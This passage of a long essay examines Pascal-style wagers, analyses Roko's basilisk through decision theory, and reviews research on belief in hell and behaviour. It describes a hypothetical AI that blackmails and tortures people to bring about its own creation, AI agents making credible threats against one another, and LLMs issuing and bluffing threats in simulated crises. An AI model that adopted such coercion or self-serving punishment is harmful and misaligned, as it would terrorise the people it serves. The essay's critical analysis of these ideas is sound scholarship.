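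Some Christians have accepted the conclusion that Kraybill mocks. In EWTN's *Conscience and Truth* (1991), an address to bishops, Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, recalls a senior colleague who thought people should be grateful that God allows so many unbelievers in good conscience. The colleague said that these unbelievers could not bear the moral burdens of faith if they came to believe, but could be saved as they were.

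The worked example can account for the colleague's concern. A reader who intends to comply but has a 10% chance of giving up has an expected utility of (0.9 × −30) + (0.1 × −980) = −125, compared with −30 for one who is certain to persevere. The harder the demands are to meet, the stronger the case for not passing them on, if the ignorant really are safe.

Heschmeyer denies that they are, and calls the colleague's view the "anti-gospel". He argues that people who have never heard of Christ still know the basic moral law and still break it, so they already need forgiveness. He can therefore compare the gospel to a cure, and withholding it does not preserve anyone's innocence. This defence of missionaries is consistent, but it rejects the priest's answer to the hunter. A missionary who gives that answer cannot also say he came to rescue the hunter from hell.

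Most missionaries are probably unsure how God treats those who have not heard. Suppose the credence in a threat that covers only the informed is still 1 in a million, and there is also some credence in a threat of the same size that covers everyone who does not comply. Listeners who comply are safe from both threats. Listeners who refuse are 980 units worse off than if nobody had told them, because they were already exposed to the universal threat and are now exposed to the other one too. Whether telling people does more good than harm depends on how many comply.

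| Credence in a threat that covers everyone | Share of listeners who must comply for telling to help on average |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 93% |
| 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

If the two threats are equally likely, about half the listeners have to comply to justify preaching. If the universal threat is ten times as likely, about one in eleven is enough. Kraybill's missionary expects no converts, so he has no reason to preach on these figures, however likely he thinks it is that the unreached are in danger. His sermon has an expected loss of 980 units for each monk, or about 106,000 in total.

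The figures count complying as a loss, which many missionaries would dispute. If a life of faith is worth having for its own sake, a listener who accepts it gains something even if there is no hell. Ratzinger objected partly to the assumption that faith is a burden people need protection from. Premise 2 of the reverse wager fails for anyone who agrees with him, but that does not help the listeners who refuse.

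Someone who passes on a threat they consider almost certainly empty has a much weaker case for spreading it than a missionary has for spreading their message. If the threat is real and the ignorant are exempt, telling others puts them in danger. If it is empty, some of them may still worry about it or pay to meet its demands. The messenger could justify telling them only by some separate benefit, such as protecting people from a fraud they are likely to meet anyway.

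Telling people not to look into something can be just as harmful, because they learn that there is something to find. Bostrom calls the risk of drawing attention to a dangerous idea an *attention hazard*, and warns that clumsy attempts to suppress such ideas often backfire. He mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A ban on discussing Roko's basilisk carries the same risk.

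Once someone has heard a threat, silence cannot make them unaware of it again. By Good's theorem, further free information should then leave them no worse off in expectation, and it may show them that they have nothing to fear. The priest may have been wrong to tell the hunter about hell, but having done so, he should also give him the evidence for and against it.

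## Does Roko's basilisk give anyone a reason to act?

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. People who never thought about it are exempt, as the ignorant were in the priest's answer to the hunter. A user called Roko posted the idea in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality that Yudkowsky founded. The name refers to the basilisk of legend, a reptile that kills with a glance.

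Roko argued that the AI might have a motive to punish people even though it does not exist yet, has sent no message and cannot change the past.

### What the post said

The blog essay *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) gives the usual version of Roko's basilisk, in which something that does not exist yet threatens people for not working hard enough to create it. The moral is usually that people had better help.

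Roko was writing for a much smaller audience, people who gave money to prevent human extinction. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a hostile account that quotes the post at length, shows that the AI he imagined was benevolent. It would pursue *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. About 150,000 people die every day, and such an AI might have saved many of them if it had existed sooner. Roko suggested that it might therefore punish donors who had known about the danger of extinction and given less than all their disposable income. He thought this might happen to the less generous half of them, while people who had ignored the problem enjoyed "a world of fun and plenty". Anyone who gave more out of fear would be even more likely to be punished, presumably because threats work on such people.

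Roko called this unjust and treated it as a reason not to build an AI with that goal. In the comments he proposed replacing CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives" on people trying to prevent extinction. When a reader said that threats of torture would bring the developers a mob with pitchforks instead of donations, Roko sided with the mob. He also suggested that individual donors could escape the threat by buying a lottery ticket and resolving to give away any winnings. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, some version of the buyer would win and donate the money.

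The retelling presents a conditional claim as a recommendation. The claim "If people build this AI, it will punish those who did not help" can be a reason either to help or to stop the project.

### Newcomb's problem

Roko's argument depends on a dispute about how to choose when somebody has already predicted the choice. The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe in *Functional Decision Theory*, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The chooser may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already left, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the chooser to leave the $1,000 behind.

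| | The predictor expected one box | The predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each column. *Causal decision theory*, the most popular theory among specialists, judges an act by what it causes, and nothing the chooser does now can change the contents of the boxes. It therefore recommends taking both. But people who follow this advice usually find the opaque box empty. On average, the two kinds of chooser receive:

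One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Two boxes: (0.99 × $1,000) + (0.01 × $1,001,000) = $11,000

People who take one box do better on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to a choice faced by twins who reason in exactly the same way. The twins sit in separate rooms, and each either cooperates or defects. They get $1 million each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, that twin gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, each twin should defect, because neither can affect the other. But two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, even though neither influences the other. In the same way, if one twin's reasoning ends in "cooperate", so does the other's.

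Under *timeless decision theory*, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2010, people should choose as though they were determining the result of a calculation everywhere it is carried out, including inside a predictor's model of them. Someone who follows the theory cooperates with the twin and takes one box. Functional decision theory is a later version of the same idea. Caspar Oesterheld applies similar reasoning to civilisations elsewhere in the universe, which could in principle cooperate with sufficiently similar strangers they will never contact.

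Functional decision theory does not treat every correlation this way. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a world in which smoking is harmless but a lesion in the arteries causes both a love of smoking and cancer. The lesion does not contain a model of anyone's decision, so giving up cigarettes would not remove it, and smoking is the right choice under the theory. Whether the basilisk can threaten anybody depends partly on whether a person today is related to a future AI as the two calculators are to each other or as the smoker is to the lesion.

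### Alice and a later Bob

Suppose Alice will die before Bob exists, but she knows his program exactly and is certain that somebody will run it. She can leave him money, which would make him 10 units better off and her 10 units worse off. If she leaves nothing, Bob can punish her by mistreating a copy of her. Doing so would make him 4 units worse off, and Alice counts it as a loss of 100.

| | Alice leaves the money | Alice leaves nothing |
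|---|---|---|
| Bob punishes people who leave nothing | Bob 10, Alice −10 | Bob −4, Alice −100 |
| Bob never punishes | Bob 10, Alice −10 | Bob 0, Alice 0 |

If Bob follows causal decision theory, he will never punish. By the time he exists, the money is either there or not, and punishing can only lose him 4 units. Alice can see this in his program, so she keeps her money.

If Bob follows timeless decision theory, he will notice that Alice has already worked through his program, so her forecast and his decision result from the same calculation. He will have 10 units if the result is "punish", because she will have foreseen it and paid, and nothing if it is "never punish". Bob therefore adopts the policy of punishing, which lets him blackmail Alice even though she died before he existed. Because she pays, he never has to carry out the punishment.

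This works only if Alice leaves something when she foresees punishment. If she leaves nothing regardless of what she finds in the program, Bob ends up with −4 if he punishes and 0 if he does not.

### Six premises

For a reader of Roko's post to be in Alice's position, all of the following have to be true:

1. Somebody builds an AI that has the power to punish people and would do so for this reason.
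2. The AI can reach its victims, or can make copies of them whose suffering matters to them.
3. The AI gains by actually punishing people, beyond what it gains from their fear.
4. The victim can model the AI well enough for the victim's choice to depend on what the AI would really do.
5. The victim would give in.
6. Helping this AI does not expose the victim to an equal or worse punishment from another one.

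RationalWiki points out that every added condition makes a story less probable, even if it also makes the story more convincing. If each of the six premises had one chance in ten of being true given those before it, the probability that all were true would be 1 in a million. That could still be high enough to favour compliance, as it was in the earlier examples, where the harm was a billion units, so the premises have to be examined one at a time. In a message a few months after the post, Roko put the chance that he had harmed himself by learning these ideas at about 1 in 500.

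### Could the AI exist and reach its victims?

The basilisk is more plausible than Yudkowsky's mugger, who claims powers from outside the Matrix, because a superintelligent AI would need no magic and people now alive might see one built.

Roko's version needs something much more specific, an AI that shares human values and tortures people for donating too little. Yudkowsky puts the probability of that at about zero, and says that if he expected a design to behave this way, he would build a different AI. Some later defenders instead suppose an AI with an arbitrary goal, which wants to exist so that it can pursue that goal. This removes the conflict with human values, but if nobody intends to build such an AI, it is hard to know what would count as helping.

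The AI could directly punish anyone still alive when it arrives. It would need a copy to punish someone who had died, but according to RationalWiki, most of the information needed to make one no longer exists. A rough copy would be easier to make, but the rougher it is, the less reason anyone has to regard its fate as their own. Yudkowsky believes that an exact copy of a person is that person. Somebody who disagrees has no selfish reason to fear the copy's punishment, although they may still care about the copy as they would about a stranger.

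Stuart Armstrong had posted a variation to LessWrong in February 2010, in which an AI runs many copies of the person it is talking to, so that the person may well be one of them. Roko did not use this variation, which would give the reader a selfish reason for fear only if the AI could make copies accurate enough to share the reader's present experience.

### Why punish after the fact?

Yudkowsky's most direct objection is that an AI able to punish anyone would already exist, so punishing would use up resources without making it have existed sooner. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) makes a similar assumption. In its games, one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn their move. It then always chooses the reply that is best for itself, so it never carries out a threat that would only hurt it. The paper acknowledges that this assumption limits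 how widely its results apply.

Some AIs would punish anyway, for example because they enjoyed it. Another might do so because its builders had programmed it to and had announced this in advance, but that would be an ordinary threat by living people, which can be understood without Newcomb's problem. The interesting exception is an AI that follows timeless or functional decision theory.

Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, argues against their theory in *On Functional Decision Theory*. One of his examples closely resembles the AI's position. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist. He prefers a miserable existence to none, so under the theory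 he should have children. An AI that tortures people because its own creation may have depended on this policy is reasoning in the same way. Schwarz thinks the example counts against the theory, and anyone who agrees should also reject the AI's supposed reason to punish.

Even an AI that accepted the theory would rather be feared without having to punish anyone. Bob receives 10 units from an Alice who pays, whether or not he means the threat. A sincere threat is better for him than a bluff only if it makes her more likely to pay, which requires her to be able to tell the two apart. Suppose there is a 30% chance that she would pay a bluffing Bob, and that punishing her for refusing would lose him 4 units. He would then do better by being sincere only if the chance of her paying a sincere Bob were above 50%.

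A defender can answer that a superintelligence might lose far less by punishing than Bob does. If Bob lost only 4 millionths of a unit, a rise in Alice's probability of about 3 in 10 million would be enough. This leaves open whether a human's choice depends at all on what the AI would really do.

### What a human would have to know

Computer scientists have worked out how programs can make bargains by reading each other's code. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes two such programs. CliqueBot cooperates only with opponents whose code is identical to its own. FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it may seem that each would wait forever for the other. They can prove that if there is a proof that both cooperate, each will find it and both will cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a result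 in logic, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can prove the statement itself. A proof that both cooperate therefore exists, and both programs find it.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) explains that such cooperation is stable, because neither side gains by switching to another program, but that mutual defection is also stable. Complete knowledge of the other side's code makes these bargains possible but does not guarantee them.

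Nobody has written the AI that Roko's post describes, so its readers have no code to inspect. *Math for AI safety* remarks that programs can be transparent to one another in a way that humans cannot, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) lists the ability to respond to another agent's code as one way AI agents may differ strategically from people. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to be blackmailed like this even if they tried to arrange it.

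The best defence of the basilisk is that it may not require exact knowledge, just as Newcomb's problem requires a predictor only slightly better than chance. A person who asks whether such an AI would punish, and an AI that asks whether to punish, are considering the same question, so their answers might be weakly correlated. The idea has also frightened some people, so it can evidently influence them.

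But those people were frightened by a blog post and its retellings, which would have been the same whatever a future AI decides. If their fear and the AI's decision are correlated at all, the correlation looks more like the one between smoking and the lesion than the one between two calculators' answers. Its direction is also uncertain, because someone convinced that an AI would torture people has a strong reason to oppose building it, which was Roko's own response. If a policy of punishing makes people less likely to help overall, the AI loses by adopting it, however few resources punishment takes.

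Blackmail is a more realistic worry among AI agents that can inspect each other or make binding commitments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that a technique for making agents keep promises may also let them make credible threats. Ransomware, for instance, works better if the hacker can commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), summarising earlier research, reports that simulating other agents can produce cooperation where distrust is the only obstacle, but can also leave agents worse off by making new threats possible.

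Present-day AI models judge threats by each other's past conduct, which an AI that does not exist yet does not have. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played opposing states in simulated nuclear crises and made 285 conditional threats, 77 of which (27%) led the opponent to de-escalate on the next turn. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to act on them, so its opponents learned to discount what it said. Claude made 34 and usually followed through, so opponents took it more seriously, although its success rate was only slightly higher, at 29% against 27%.

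### Who would give in?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent following functional decision theory would refuse blackmail, because a blackmailer who can predict the refusal has no reason to make the demand.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) discusses a blackmailer who already has the agent's original program and uses it to predict the agent's behaviour. An agent that follows causal decision theory sees no point in resolving now to refuse, because its resolution cannot affect a copy the blackmailer already has. The paper looks for a theory on which the agent recognises that the copy will reach the same conclusion, which makes resolving to refuse worthwhile.

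Schwarz thinks this advice is "insane" once the demand has arrived. If a person can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, and will never face such a choice again, they should pay. People who refuse are seldom blackmailed, but that doesn't help someone who is already being blackmailed. He adds, however, that refusal does not require a new decision theory. A proud person who would rather be ruined than submit has different utilities, so under causal decision theory that person should refuse.

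Putting the two sides together shows where the AI could have a motive to punish.

| | The victim pays if the threat is credible | The victim always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The AI follows causal decision theory | No motive | No motive |
| The AI follows timeless or functional decision theory | A motive, if the victim can tell what the AI would really do | No motive |

David Auerbach wrote in *Slate* in 2014 that the danger was to people committed to timeless decision theory. The table suggests that the danger would be to people who give in, whichever theory they hold. But nobody has proved that every version of timeless decision theory recommends refusing such threats. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to calculate what would follow if their theory gave different advice.

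A policy of refusing to give in to threats works badly when the threatener cannot observe it. This is less of a problem with the basilisk because, as RationalWiki points out, an AI that could not tell whether someone would refuse would not have a good enough model of them to blackmail them. An AI might still punish a whole group because most of its members would give in. But if it can model people individually, it gains nothing by punishing those who refuse.

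AI agents can be given the opposite policy. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model always to give in to highly effective threats and never to non-credible ones, such as a threat to kill an immortal being. An agent with these instructions could be worth blackmailing if the threatener could make its threat credible, but the basilisk has no way to do that for a human reader.

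### Rival AIs

In the original discussion, Yudkowsky pointed out that one could just as reasonably imagine an AI with the opposite policy. The supercomputer in a Harlan Ellison story, for example, hates humanity for creating it, and would presumably be harshest to the people who had helped. According to RationalWiki, Roko himself wrote in 2020 that the many-gods objection defeats both the basilisk and Pascal's Wager.

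Just imagining an AI that would punish people for helping to create it does not cancel the threat, for the same reasons that applied to gods. Roko's argument also gives some reason to think such an AI is less likely than one that would punish people for not helping, since most AIs with goals would prefer to exist. But by the same argument, if one possible AI would punish people who did not help to create it, so would others, and they cannot all be the AI that takes control.

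Suppose there is a 1 in a million chance that some such AI will do a billion units of harm to a person who did not help it, and that helping one does the helper 50 units of harm. With only one candidate AI, helping removes an expected loss of 1,000 units and is worthwhile. With 100 equally likely candidates, helping one removes an expected loss of only 10. Helping is worthwhile only if there are fewer than 20 candidates. If each AI instead punished only people who had helped a competitor, helping one would make a person a target for the other 99.

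Rival AIs do not settle the matter alone, because a larger harm would make the first calculation favour helping the likeliest candidate again. A defender might also say that AIs able to bargain without contact could agree on a common demand, such as hastening AI of any kind. But no human could know the terms of that agreement, which might equally forbid blackmail. Yudkowsky suggested in 2010 that a friendly AI would try to cancel the effects of blackmail so that nobody had a motive for it. The punishing AI would also have reason for caution, as RationalWiki notes, because it could not rule out that it was in a simulation run by a more powerful AI to see whether it would torture people.

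People who accept causal decision theory can reject the basilisk because the punishment would come too late to help the AI. People who prefer timeless decision theory need the point about refusal, or one of the replies that hold on either theory: that bluffing takes fewer resources than punishing, that humans lack the necessary knowledge, and that other AIs might make contrary demands. After all these replies, someone may still give the threat a tiny probability. Even if they multiply it by an enormous harm, they have no clear course of action, because nobody knows which AI to help or whether helping would reduce the danger or increase it.

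### Help to build it, or avoid thinking about it?

In the popular retelling of Roko's basilisk, as in Pascal's Wager, one should act to avoid the risk of an enormous loss, in this case by helping to build the AI. But the same story also supports a reverse wager with an incompatible conclusion, that the safe course is not to think about the AI at all.

| | Learn more about the AI? | Tell other people? | Help to build it? |
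|---|---|---|---|
| Wager form | Yes, to find out what it demands | Yes, if recruiting counts as help | Yes |
| Reverse wager | No | No | No |
| Roko's own conclusion | Enough to avoid the design | Yes, the designers | No |

To comply, a person must learn which AI to help and how. The more precisely they know this, the closer they come to Alice's position, in which blackmail becomes possible. Avoiding the subject keeps them out of that position but leaves them unable to help. A follower of the wager form who recruits others also endangers them, by the standards of the reverse wager.

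The hunter became accountable as soon as he heard about God and sin, but merely hearing of the basilisk does not expose a person to its threat, because the AI gains nothing from a victim whose choice does not depend on its real policy. Someone who has heard of it can still follow the advice not to model it in detail, and loses nothing by doing so, since nobody knows how to build such a model. The advice is no reason to avoid examining the argument, because recognising that the threat requires knowledge humans lack does not give anyone that knowledge.

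### The LessWrong ban

Yudkowsky responded to Roko's post by calling him an idiot. He told readers not to think about superintelligent blackmailers "in sufficient detail", because only doing so could give them a motive to carry out their threats. He recommended accepting beneficial bargains with distant agents and ignoring all blackmail, and doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger. He then deleted the post and its comments and banned the subject, saying it had caused some readers psychological harm.

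One user protested by threatening to email right-wing bloggers each time a moderator deleted a post. The emails were meant to provoke harmful regulation and so make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely. Yudkowsky did not give in.

Yudkowsky gave a fuller account on Reddit in 2014. He wrote that he had been foolish to shout at Roko and had never believed an AI pursuing CEV would torture anyone. He was shocked that someone who thought he had found an idea that would lead AIs to torture people who had it would immediately publish it. Yudkowsky feared that some unknown variant of the argument might work, and he saw no benefit to readers that could justify the risk. He admitted that he had failed to make clear that he was not endorsing Roko's argument, and he has called the deletion "a huge mistake".

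This account is consistent with what he wrote in 2010, when he already doubted that anyone had the necessary knowledge. But he also wrote in his original comment that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more motive to do extremely evil things. Readers had some reason to conclude that he took the danger seriously, even if they were wrong to think he accepted Roko's scenario.

The ban also removed the replies, most of which had argued against the basilisk. People who were worried about it could no longer find the objections on LessWrong, and some wrote to RationalWiki's editors for help. For several years RationalWiki was the main source on the basilisk, which helps to explain why the retelling replaced Roko's argument. After the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk in 2014, one reader said in the LessWrong discussion *Todays xkcd* that trying to hush the matter up had been a mistake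 and that Roko's post should have been "a teaching moment". LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015.

By then the story had spread well beyond the blog. A user had named it "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011, after a 1988 David Langford story about an image that kills people who see it. The singer Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a 2015 music video, and in 2018 the press reported that she and Elon Musk had met because he had thought of the same pun. In its coverage, The Conversation compared the basilisk with Pascal's Wager, since both assume "a vengeful Almighty". In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), the anthropologist Beth Singler also discusses the resemblance. She treats the episode as an example of implicit religion, in which a community that rejects religion returns to religious stories and forms of argument.

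## How do people respond to such threats?

According to the wager form, even a small credence in a terrible enough punishment should govern what a person does. Psychologists and economists have studied whether it does in practice, mainly by looking at belief in hell. The effects they have measured are far smaller than multiplying credence by harm would predict, and some did not appear when other researchers repeated the experiment. There is even less evidence on AI threats, and most of it is what a few people have written about themselves and each other.

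### Belief in hell, crime and growth

Shariff and Rhemtulla (2012), in *Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates*, combined surveys of 143,197 people in 67 countries with United Nations figures for ten crimes, including theft, assault and homicide. The surveys, run from 1981 to 2007, asked people whether they believed in heaven and in hell. Shariff and Rhemtulla estimated how the average crime rate varied with each belief, holding the other fixed. The table gives their results in standard deviations, a measure of how far countries typically lie from the average. The last row adds the two effects.

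| Change in a country's beliefs | Predicted change in crime | Predicted change, allowing for 13 other factors |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in hell rises by 1, belief in heaven stays the same | −1.94 | −1.70 |
| Belief in heaven rises by 1, belief in hell stays the same | +1.96 | +1.82 |
| Both rise by 1 | +0.02 | +0.12 |

In nearly every country more people believe in heaven than in hell, by up to 40 percentage points. This gap alone accounts for 54% of the variation in crime rates, with more crime where the gap is wider. The two beliefs usually rise and fall together, and when both rise by the same amount the predicted crime rate hardly changes. So although the first row seems to show that fear of hell is a powerful deterrent, a country with more believers in hell is not necessarily more law-abiding.

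Once the other factors are included, belief in hell predicts lower rates of only four of the ten crimes (assault, drug crime, rape and theft) by the strict standard Shariff and Rhemtulla recommend. The recorded rates of these four crimes depend heavily on whether victims report them and how the police count them. Homicides are harder to leave out of the records, but the estimate for homicide is less than half as large as the one for assault and does not meet the standard.

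The economists Robert Barro and Rachel McCleary reported in 2003 that belief in hell also goes with faster economic growth. Across 41 countries, those with one standard deviation more belief in hell grew about one percentage point a year faster, with church attendance and other factors held fixed. Belief in heaven had a similar but weaker relationship with growth, which does not fit well with a theory that fear improves conduct and comfort worsens it. Durlauf, Kourtellos and Tan (2010) reproduced most of these results in *Is God in the Details?*, but the results changed when they altered the statistical model. When they averaged over many reasonable models, they found little evidence that religion helps to predict differences in income between countries.

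Studies like these treat each country as a separate piece of evidence, although neighbouring countries, and countries whose cultures have a common origin, resemble each other in many ways. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) generated artificial data for 236 nations in which two variables had no effect on each other. When both variables clustered strongly by region, ordinary regression found a relationship in up to 77% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The paper also reanalysed 12 published correlations on other subjects and found that six were compatible with no relationship.

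Shariff and Rhemtulla looked for their pattern within four separate parts of the world and found it in three. Claessens and colleagues argue that dividing the data this way does not solve the problem, because the countries within each region are still related. Even a sound correlation between countries would not show who is being deterred. Shariff and Rhemtulla suggest that a society with a forgiving God may come to value forgiveness over punishment in general, in which case crime could rise without any individual weighing the risk of hell.

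### Reminders of God in the laboratory

In one study that Shariff and Rhemtulla summarise, the students who believed most strongly in an angry, punishing God were the least likely to cheat on an academic task, while those who believed in a comforting, forgiving God cheated more. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not assign the students their beliefs.

A second study assigned Christian participants to write for ten minutes about a forgiving God, a punishing God, a forgiving human, a punishing human or a neutral subject. They then solved anagrams and paid themselves for correct answers, apparently in private. Those who had written about a forgiving God took nearly two dollars too much on average. Those who had written about a punishing God or about either kind of human took less than 50 cents too much, and did not differ reliably from the neutral group.

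This is evidence that the thought of forgiveness encourages petty theft. It is only weak evidence about whether the thought of punishment prevents it, because the neutral group stole so little that a threat could hardly have reduced the amount.

Other results in this field have failed to replicate. A well-known experiment from 2007 reported that subtle reminders of God made people more generous in an anonymous game. FORRT's *God Is Watching You*, part of a record of replication attempts, lists two replications of it, one with Japanese students, and both failed. Nine published studies had all found that reminders of God encourage people to take risks, but *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* describes two large replications, with 1,104 participants in total, that did not find the effect.

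In *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers*, Billingsley, Gomes and McCullough (2018) tested subtle and open reminders of religion using a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. Subtle reminders made no difference, even to religious people. Open reminders had a small but reliable effect on religious people only. If fear were responsible, the effect should have been stronger in those who saw God as punishing, but it was not in either of the two experiments.

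### Sharing coins with distant believers

Most laboratory participants come from wealthy countries, and many are students. Lang, Purzycki and colleagues (2019), in *Moralizing gods, impartiality, and religious parochialism across 15 societies*, studied the question among 2,228 people, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Hindus in Mauritius and Buddhists in Tyva, a Russian republic in southern Siberia. At each site, the researchers chose a god who local people said watches how humans treat one another and punishes misconduct.

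In one game the player sat alone with 30 coins, two cups and a die with two colours. One cup was for the player and the other for an unknown person of the same religion in a distant village. Before each roll the player silently chose a cup. If one colour came up, the coin went into the chosen cup. Otherwise it went into the other cup. Nobody else knew the choice, so players could easily cheat, and no single coin could show that they had. Over many rolls, though, honest players should put about half the coins in each cup.

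People who gave their god the highest score for watching and punishing had 26% higher odds of giving a coin to the distant stranger than those who gave the lowest. The 95% interval is wide, from 6% to 49%. For someone near an even split, the estimate is about 1.7 more coins out of 30. In a dictator game with ten coins, the same difference in belief went with up to 1.25 more coins for the stranger. Ratings of the god as rewarding made no consistent difference, which suggests that punishment matters more than reward.

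It is less clear whether the belief causes the honesty. At most sites, Lang and colleagues also reminded some players of the god, for instance by having them play inside a temple. These players treated distant believers the same way that players without a reminder did. Lang and colleagues think players were already dividing the coins so evenly that a reminder could not make the division fairer. This is plausible, but it means that their study, like the anagram study, does not test whether a threat restrains anybody.

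In *Gods are watching and so what?*, Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues (2023) used data from the same project to test whether the content of the threat matters. They asked people what angered their god and counted how many of the answers were moral offences, such as hurting others. Followers of gods who were angrier about immorality were not reliably more honest or generous. They also review an experiment among the Ik of Uganda, in which reminding people of supernatural punishment increased gifts to a needy member of their community, and a study in several cultures that found no clear link between such beliefs and donations.

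The games are an imperfect test of the Wager, because many of these gods do not threaten anything like endless torment. Still, believers who think a powerful being is watching differ from their neighbours by a coin or two in how they play.

### Smilansky's puzzle

In *Reversing Pascal*, the philosopher Saul Smilansky (2022) starts from the same mismatch between professed belief and conduct. He considers people who say they believe in an all-knowing God who forbids theft, serious lying and adultery and punishes these offences with hell. If they do believe this, committing the offences is plainly foolish, yet many such people carry on affairs for years or repeatedly cheat their customers. Smilansky imagines a state with perfect surveillance and very severe penalties. Its citizens would surely commit far fewer crimes than people elsewhere, so he wonders why believers who think they live under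 perfect surveillance do not behave the same way.

He considers three explanations:

1. These people are extremely weak-willed.
2. They are extremely irrational.
3. They do not really believe in God, or believe only weakly.

The first two may be true of some people, he says, but not of enough of them. An adulterer who gives up a meeting because his wife might find out shows that he has the willpower to resist temptation and the sense to see a risk, in the same situation where he ignores God. Smilansky concludes that many apparent believers who behave like this have little or no belief. He does not say this of most religious people.

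Christians may instead expect forgiveness. Smilansky accepts that this explains some cases but doubts that it explains most, because it applies only to certain kinds of Christian, nobody controls when they die, and repentance planned in advance is hardly sincere. He quotes Maimonides, the medieval Jewish philosopher, who held that God will not help someone repent if they say, "I will sin and then, repent".

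These are good reasons why people should not count on forgiveness, but the puzzle is about what they actually do. The anagram study suggests that thinking about a forgiving God can make people behave less strictly, and probably not all of them first check whether their theology allows it. Smilansky is also quick to dismiss the delay before punishment, on the grounds that people will go to great lengths to protect a pension decades away. But many people also save far too little for old age, and no one takes this as evidence that they don't believe it will come.

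Weak belief is also hard to defend as an explanation, at least for anyone who accepts Pascal's reasoning. Suppose that an affair is worth 50 units to someone and that hell would be a loss of a billion. If we multiply credence by harm, the affair is a mistake unless their credence in being punished for it is below 5 in 100 million. Even a person with a credence of 1%, whom most of us would call an unbeliever, should not have the affair. Weak belief therefore solves the puzzle only if people do not let small credences in enormous harms decide what they do. They may be wrong to live like that, but Smilansky's evidence suggests that they do, and that hardly anybody actually reasons as the Wager describes.

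### Is a secular life the safer bet?

Smilansky then reverses the Wager, making unbelief the better bet, as Martin's Perverse Master does. An adulterer who only appears to believe in God is deceiving people about his whole way of life, since he prays in public, teaches his children to obey God and condemns others. A secular adulterer has only the adultery to answer for. A God who cares about morality would presumably punish the hypocrite more, so someone who fears that they may one day do serious wrong would be safer living openly without religion.

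The argument needs more than the claim that many wrongdoers have weak beliefs. It also depends on how much religion reduces the chance of serious wrongdoing. Let *d* be the extra punishment for hypocrisy, as a fraction of the punishment for the wrong itself, and suppose that every religious wrongdoer is a hypocrite. Religious life is then safer if it reduces the chance of serious wrongdoing by more than

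*d* / (1 + *d*)

If hypocrisy adds a tenth to the punishment, a reduction of 9% is enough. If it doubles the punishment, religion has to cut the chance by half. (This assumes that the punishment is finite.)

Smilansky concedes that a large enough reduction would favour religion, but he doubts that there is one. He notes that Japan, the Czech Republic and the Scandinavian countries have little religion and little crime, while the United States has a lot of both for a Western democracy. These comparisons have the same weaknesses as the studies of hell and crime. He also reports that religious people admit to somewhat less infidelity, though they may be less willing to admit it. Nobody has measured the reduction well enough to tell whether it passes the threshold, and nobody knows the value of *d*.

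He also assumes that God does not damn people for unbelief itself, the possibility that worried Pascal's readers. Suppose that one person in five will do serious wrong, whether or not they are religious, and that one possible God judges only conduct and doubles the punishment for hypocrites. Another possible God damns all unbelievers and all serious wrongdoers.

| | Expected punishment under a God who judges only conduct | Expected punishment under a God who also damns unbelievers |
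|---|---|---|
| Secular life | 0.2 | 1 |
| Religious life | 0.4 | 0.2 |

On these figures, secular life is safer only if the God in the right-hand column is less than a quarter as likely as the other. Smilansky would think that God is this unlikely, because he considers a God who cares more about ritual than morality unworthy of worship. But that argument is about which God is more probable, and the psychology of lapsed believers has no bearing on it.

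Another, simpler way to avoid the danger is to admit one's doubts. The people Smilansky describes mostly grew up in a religion, lost their faith and kept quiet to protect their families and friendships. Someone who takes up Pascal's advice knows they have doubts, and could make an acceptance wager by going to church without pretending to believe. If they later did something terrible, they would be no more of a fraud than their secular neighbour.

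### Fear that outlasts reassurance

Some people react to the threat of hell as Smilansky would expect of a firm believer. He gives the example of Samuel Johnson, the 18th-century writer, who told friends that he expected to be damned. When one asked what he meant, Johnson replied, "Sent to Hell, Sir, and punished everlastingly". Smilansky remarks that Johnson's sins were not very impressive, so the fear seems to have tormented a fairly decent man who needed little deterring.

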